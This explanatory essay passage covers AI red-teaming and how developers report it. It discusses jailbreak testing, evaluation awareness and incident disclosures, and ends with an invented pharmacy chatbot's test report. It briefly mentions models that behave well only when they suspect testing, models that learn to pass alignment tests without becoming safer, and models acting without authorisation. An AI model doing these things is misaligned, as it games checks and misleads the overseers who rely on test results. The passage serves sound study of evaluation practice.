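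Findings also go out of date. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an updated system may no longer have the risks that testers found, and that a single exercise may underestimate other risks. But developers don't always respond quickly. When researchers found they could get ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data, they told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. According to Feffer and colleagues, OpenAI made its changes only after the paper came out, and this was a rare case of a clear public response.

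A successful jailbreak may reveal only information that an attacker could find elsewhere. Researchers often test models by asking how to build a bomb, although Wikipedia and popular novels contain related information. Feffer and colleagues explain that the question is useful because developers say their models should refuse it, so an answer proves that the safeguard failed. To prove that the model also made someone more dangerous, researchers would need a comparison group, as in Anthropic's trial on biological weapons.

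A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic reported that this suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little idea of how it changed the model's behaviour.

### Has reporting improved?

Feffer and colleagues said a report should at least give the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model had undergone. By this standard, the best reports of 2026 are better than those of 2023 but still incomplete. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes what five outside groups tested and includes Apollo's doubts about its own results. But it gives a testing period in days for only one group, so readers can't tell how much effort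 the others made.

Developers are also publishing more about failures that occur outside planned tests. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). These reports can reveal problems that red teams missed. However, Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an incident.

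More disclosure has not made the results easy to compare. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, describe companies as rushing towards greater transparency, but still ask how to make their disclosures more consistent. Both have ties to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with its own recommendations for disclosure, so they have an interest in the answer. Research papers also frequently define success rates ambiguously, according to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and their code often omits how the researchers calculated the figures.

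Cotra points out that when developers publish their models' scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests. Fuller reports wouldn't solve this problem. Outsiders can reduce it by using tests the developer has never seen, but then the questions can't all be published in advance.

### What a report must state

Readers need to know how the testers searched as well as what they found, especially if they found nothing, because the quality of the search is then the only evidence. The table applies this to the invented pharmacy and adds more invented details.

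| What to state | The pharmacy's report |
|---|---|
| System and dates | The website chatbot in the two weeks before launch, with all safeguards on, and the version of the developer's model |
| Threat model and definition of failure | Pranksters and customers in pain; for doses, any advice that could take an adult over the daily limit, as judged by two pharmacists |
| Testers and effort | Two pharmacists, one security tester and six customers, who spent 160 hours in total |
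| Choice of tests | Testers looked for questions likely to fail, so the results don't estimate how often customers get bad advice |
| Attempts and failures | Seven failures in 20 repeats of the message about the sachet |
| Repairs and retests | New instructions for the chatbot, then no failures in 20 repeats of the same message |
| Other tests | 300 questions chosen at random from customers' emails, with no failures |
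| Gaps | No questions about children's doses and none in languages other than English |
| Anything withheld, and why | The wording of two jailbreaks that still work on other companies' chatbots |

This report shows that the chatbot used to give dangerous advice about the sachet and is now less likely to. It may still give it sometimes, because 20 safe answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% for that message. The report also shows that nobody has checked whether the chatbot gives safe doses for a four-year-old.
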